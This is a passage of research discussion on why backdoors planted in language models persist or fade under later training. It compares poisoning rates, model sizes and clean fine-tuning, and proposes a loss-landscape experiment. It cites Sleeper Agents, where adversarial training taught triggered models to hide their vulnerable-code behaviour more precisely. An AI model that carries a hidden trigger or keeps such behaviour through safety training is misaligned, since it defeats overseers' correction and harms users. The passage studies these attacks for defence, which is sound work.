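Model size can't explain the whole conflict, because the pretraining study includes models as small as those that forgot. In the P-Trojan experiments, the rare-token trigger did best in the smallest model, the opposite of the trend in *Sleeper Agents*. But three models from two families, with triggers of different lengths, are too few to establish a trend, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model had initially learned the backdoor to only 46%.

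The criteria for persistence also differ. An attack on pretraining counted as persistent if the final model behaved measurably differently from a clean one. That can happen at a success rate that the P-Trojan comparison would count as failure.

More plausible explanations are how thoroughly the model learned the behaviour and whether later training counteracted it. Poisoning 40% of a small dataset gives the model little exposure to the backdoor, whereas 0.1% of a pretraining set is a large amount of text spread over the whole of training. Clean SST-2 examples also teach the model to give ordinary answers to the same prompts without a few tokens, so they oppose the backdoor more directly than general safety training opposes a habit of writing vulnerable code in a particular year. This can't be the full explanation, though, because BadNet-CE in the smallest model kept 91% after training on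 clean SST-2 data, then lost most of what remained when trained on mathematics and code.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues adversarially trained models on prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the real trigger. Some models learned to recognize the trigger more precisely instead of losing the behaviour. Flatness would not predict this result, in which the weight changes affected the backdoor without removing it.

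An experiment could settle this by planting the same trigger in models of several sizes, varying the amount of poison, and giving every model the same later training. The experimenter would measure how far that training moves each model's weights and plot the backdoor loss along the direction of movement, continuing until the attack fails. If the attack fails only at a much greater distance in larger or more heavily poisoned models, relative to the length of their weights, then the width of the low-loss region partly explains why their backdoors persist. If it fails at about the same distance in every model but later training moves some models less, the difference in persistence comes from the training and not from the shape of the loss.
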